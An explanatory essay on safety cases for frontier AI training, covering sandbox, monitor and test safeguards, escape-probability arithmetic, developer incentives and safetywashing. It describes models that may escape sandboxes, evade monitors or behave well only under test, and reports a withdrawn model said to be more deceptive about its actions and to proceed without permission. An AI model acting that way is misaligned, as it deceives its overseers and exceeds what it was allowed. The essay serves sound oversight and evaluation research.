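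On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the model's later use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model could advance to its next stage.

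A simplified case built on OpenAI's three technical safeguards might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't teach the model to attack outside systems | Reviews of training tasks; tests of the model | The model may behave well only when it recognises a test |
| If it tries, the sandbox holds | Other models' repeated attempts to break out | Escape routes that nobody has tried |
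| If the sandbox fails, a monitor stops the run in time | Share of known misbehaviour that the monitor catches | New kinds of misbehaviour |

Funders can judge research by the gaps it closes in a safety case. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of trying to break out during a training run, the sandbox has a 5% chance of failing, and the monitor has a 20% chance of missing the escape. If these events are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 1 in 1,000. Research that halves the monitor's misses lowers this to 1 in 2,000.

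But a model that can defeat the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitor. If the monitor misses 80% of the escapes that get past the sandbox, the chance of an undetected escape is 1 in 250. A study of whether the two safeguards fail together could therefore change the estimate more than a better monitor would. The study wouldn't make the run safer by itself, but its results could lead the developer to postpone the run.

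An applicant for funding could name the claim in a safety case that the work would test, the current evidence for that claim, and the result that would lead a reviewer to reject the case. This doesn't require an estimate of *R*, but a developer must have written a safety case and shown it to outsiders. The work may still avert little harm if the real danger is one the case doesn't mention.

### The developer writes the argument

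One objection to safety cases for AI is that the company that wants to train the model also writes the argument that training is safe. The company knows the system best, but it has a strong incentive to look for evidence that supports its argument. Operators of nuclear plants also write their own safety cases, but a regulator can refuse them permission to operate.

OpenAI's guidelines include some protection against this. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes a "dissent report", in which another employee looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk. The training team has to respond to it. The chief scientist and the senior leaders responsible for research and safety then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check that the argument is valid.

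These rules are sensible, but the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards at each new level of capability. According to InfoCom, the proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficient case for a highly advanced system. One of his worries is that the method relies on listing the risks. People shown an incomplete fault tree tend not to notice the missing branches, and a reviewer reading a long, orderly safety case may also overlook the risks it omits. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Developers who don't count such attempts risk discarding precursors, which are some of the best evidence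 a safety case could contain.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on experience from older safety-critical industries to criticise how alignment researchers have used safety cases. A funder could test the reviewers of safety cases by planting serious flaws in some of the cases without telling them which. If the reviewers approved most of the flawed cases, their approval of a real one would be little evidence that the case was sound.

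### Telling a safety gain from a capability gain

Much of the evidence in a safety case will be test scores, and a better score doesn't always mean that safety research has worked. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, combined each model's results on standard tests of ability into a single capability score, then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score across many models. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly, so a developer could train a generally better model and present its higher score on one of them as progress in safety.

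More recent evidence shows that safety can also get worse as models advance. InfoCom reports OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to an interview quoted by thezvi, Astra was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission.

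An evaluator can start by estimating how much of a safety improvement would be expected from greater capability alone. Suppose that, across existing models, safety scores rise by 0.8 points for every point of capability. A new model scores 20 points higher than the old one on both capability and safety. Capability accounts for 16 of those safety points, leaving at most 4 for the new safety method.

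A better approach is a controlled comparison, in which researchers train two copies of the same model with the same data and computing power but use the safety method on only one. They then test both for safety and general ability. If the copy trained with the method scores higher only on safety, the method probably caused the improvement. If that copy is much less capable, it may be safer only because it refuses to do much, and developers are unlikely to adopt the method.

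Both approaches depend on a good measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from internal code.

A benchmark whose scores correlate with capability can still measure something valuable. If more capable models give fewer dangerous medical answers, patients are better off. But companies already spend heavily on improving capability, so this improvement would probably have come without the safety grant, and *n* is close to zero. Independence from capability isn't enough to make a benchmark useful, since a score based on coin tosses would also be independent of capability.
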